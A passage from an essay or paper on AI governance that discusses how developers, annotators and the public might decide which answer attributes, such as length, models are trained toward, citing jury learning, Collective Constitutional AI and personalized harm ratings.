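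Developers can at least publish the attribute they correct for and the rate they aim for, so that other people can challenge both. The reference policy's rate depends on the data and methods used in earlier training, so keeping that rate isn't a neutral choice.

Other procedures give annotators or the public more say. In jury learning, which Coyne discusses, the developer models each annotator separately and chooses which groups should decide, and in what proportions. This makes the balance of views explicit but leaves it up to the developer. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group chooses written principles, and a language model applies them to individual answers. The group might decide that answers should be no longer than necessary, but a model that favors long answers could misapply that principle.

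Consultation also depends on what people are asked. When people compare two answers, nobody asks them whether length should count. Coyne suggests wording questions so that annotators know how the developer will use their judgments, for example by asking whether the system should be able to produce a particular output. A developer could similarly show a panel answers written to several length targets and let the panel choose one of the targets.

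Some attributes, such as answer length, don't need a collective decision because users can choose them for themselves with little effect on anyone else. Li and colleagues found that personalized models predicted people's harm ratings better, but letting each user define harm wouldn't protect others from what that user does. Coyne thinks developers should mostly decide style, but sees a stronger case for binding public input on politically controversial questions because those decisions affect the whole community.
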